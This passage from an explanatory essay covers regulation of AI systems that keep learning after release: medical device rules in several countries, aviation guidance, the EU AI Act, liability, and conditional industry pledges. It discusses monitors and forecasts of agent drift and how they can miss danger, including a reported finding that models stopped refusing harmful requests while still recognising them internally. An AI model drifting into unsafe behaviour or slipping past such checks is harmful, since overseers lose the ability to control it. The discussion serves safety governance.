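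China is stricter. Its regulator does not allow a device to learn while in use, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*. A maker that retrains a device on new data has to apply again if the device's performance changes by a statistically significant amount, apparently even if it improves. The regulator normally treats any change to the algorithm itself as major, so Fibresolve's update would probably have needed a new application in China.

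*A decade of review in global regulation and research* reports that Japan's regulator also tends to approve locked versions. It warns that locking gives up some of the advantages of AI, and that slow reviews can delay significant improvements. According to *Data-driven medical devices and the EU MDR*, the EU's medical device rules have no explicit provision for approving algorithms that keep learning after release, which may lead makers to lock them.

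### Models in aircraft

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has also limited its machine learning guidance to models that finish training before they enter service. Aviation authorities approve a particular design, and each aircraft of that type has to match it. A model that kept learning in flight would soon differ from the approved design, and the models on aircraft that flew different routes would diverge from each other.

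The restriction is guidance, not a permanent legal ban. It is also probably less of a burden on aircraft makers than a similar rule would be on AI companies, because runways and aircraft change much more slowly than the software libraries a coding agent has to work with.

### What the EU AI Act allows

The EU's AI Act lets high-risk systems, such as those used in medicine or hiring, continue to learn under certain conditions. Before selling such a system, its maker must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that a "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Changes that the maker defined in the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation don't require a new one.

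A company that sold software for ranking job applicants could use this exception to let the software adapt to each employer within stated limits. But the Act doesn't specify how detailed the description of future changes must be. If regulators accepted a vague description, the exception could cover almost anything the software learned. The Act also requires makers of high-risk systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs.

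None of these duties applies yet. As The National Law Review reported in July 2026, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date is for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, including medical devices.

The Act's duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind most agents, already apply. Goemans, Altman and colleagues note in *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (2026) that the code of practice for these models requires companies to keep monitoring them after release. Monitoring may reveal that a model has drifted, but it does not stop a company from updating the weights. A general coding agent may not count as high-risk, so EU law would probably restrict its learning much less than a medical device's.

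### Rules written for finished products

Wilf-Townsend (2025) argues in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* that rules that treat a model as a finished product would work less well for models that keep changing. The AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53, for example, use the amount of computing power used in training to decide which models need stricter rules. That figure would become a poorer guide to a model's abilities if the model kept learning from its users. If every user's version changed separately, there would be at least as many models to regulate as users.

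It would also be harder to decide who was responsible for harm. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer takes care to prevent its model from discriminating by race, and a second company adapts the model for insurers. An insurance agent then uses it for some time and unintentionally teaches it to discriminate against clients. The insurance agent caused the change but may have been unable to foresee it, while the developer understood the risk but no longer controlled the model. The developer of a frozen model usually both understands the risk and controls the model, so it is easier to hold the developer responsible.

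Regulators could inspect each user's version, but this could expose private information. They could also regulate how developers allow their models to change, much as the FDA does with change control plans. Wilf-Townsend accepts that none of this may be necessary if continual learning turns out to be little more than better memory.

### Letting agents learn under conditions

AI companies could replace a strict frozen-weights pledge with a promise to deploy learning agents only under agreed conditions. Besides limits on drift, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests logging what a model has learned, separating the parts that learn from the parts that keep it safe, and having regulators monitor it continuously. A log could help investigators work out whether a harmful action came from the original training or from what the agent learned later, but it would not prevent the harm.

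Testing is practical when all customers share one model, but not when each customer's model learns separately. To be 95 percent confident that an agent complies with fewer than 1 percent of a certain kind of harmful request, a company needs about 300 random test requests with no failures, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. A company can easily run those tests on one shared update. If a million customers each had an agent that changed every night, the company would need 300 million tests a night for that one kind of harm.

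The Oxford essay considers checking a model's internal mechanisms instead. If researchers knew which 50 internal features made a model refuse harmful requests, they could check those features after every update. This might catch damage before the model's behaviour changed. The tools for this do not exist yet, and choosing the right features would be difficult. Cao and colleagues found that models could still recognise harmful requests internally after they had stopped refusing them, so a check of recognition alone would have missed the damage.

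Pacchiardi and colleagues propose forecasting how an agent will change. Before release, evaluators would let many copies of the agent learn in a sandbox, a controlled environment with simulated users and deliberate attacks. They would pause the learning at regular intervals to test each copy, then use the results to train a monitor, a second model that predicts an agent's future behaviour from its current state and expected experience. If the monitor predicted that a customer's agent was about to become unsafe, the company could pause its learning or restore an earlier version.

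The forecasts might fail because the agent's learning is chaotic, meaning that tiny differences grow exponentially. If two nearly identical agents start with a gap of g₀, the gap after time t is roughly:

> g(t) = g₀e^(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. If the gap doubled every week, measuring the agent's starting state ten times more precisely would extend a reliable forecast by only about 3.3 weeks. Weather forecasters face the same problem.

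Learning might also settle into several different patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the sandbox. A thousand simulated agents could all turn out harmless while a rare sequence of experiences made a real one dangerous. A single bad run would prove that the danger exists, but testing can't rule it out, however many runs are harmless. Attackers would make this worse by deliberately looking for the rare sequences.

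Pacchiardi and colleagues don't know how common these problems are in real systems, and they want evaluators to find out using agents that already learn through context and stored notes. They also suggest designing agents to be more predictable. One option is an update rule that makes slightly different versions of an agent converge. Another is to limit how much experience an agent can accumulate, so that it never learns beyond the period for which forecasts are reliable. They acknowledge that developers would be free to ignore these suggestions.

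### Whether conditions would hold a pledge together

Allowing some learning would make a pledge easier to keep. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, mutual restraint was worth 3 a month to each company, and rivals had to catch a breach within six months. If letting companies sell learning agents that passed the tests raised that value to 4, and nothing else changed, rivals would have 13 months to catch a breach.

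But the conditions would also make breaches harder to prove. An undeclared change in the hash of an agent's weights is enough to breach a strict pledge. If the pledge is conditional, an auditor would also have to decide whether the change stayed within the limits. The company could dispute the measurement, as governments did under the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and the dispute could easily use up the extra seven months.

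A company that judged its own compliance could also use the conditions to avoid its pledge. It might write a plan broad enough to allow any update that made its agent more helpful. A voluntary pledge would need at least an outside reviewer who could refuse a plan, as the FDA can. It would also need the mirror-life scientists' rule on the burden of proof, because forecasts like those Pacchiardi and colleagues propose may often be inconclusive.

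Medicine offers some reassurance that allowing exceptions under demanding conditions needn't create an easy way around a restriction. The FDA's guidance has covered self-updating devices since 2024, but no maker is known to have received authorisation for one. This may be because the conditions are hard to meet, or because makers gain little from updates that nobody has checked. AI companies would gain more from such updates, especially from business customers who wanted agents trained on their own work.

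Shared updates are therefore the best candidates for exceptions. The case for allowing personal weight updates now is much weaker, because nobody has shown that forecasts could replace tests.
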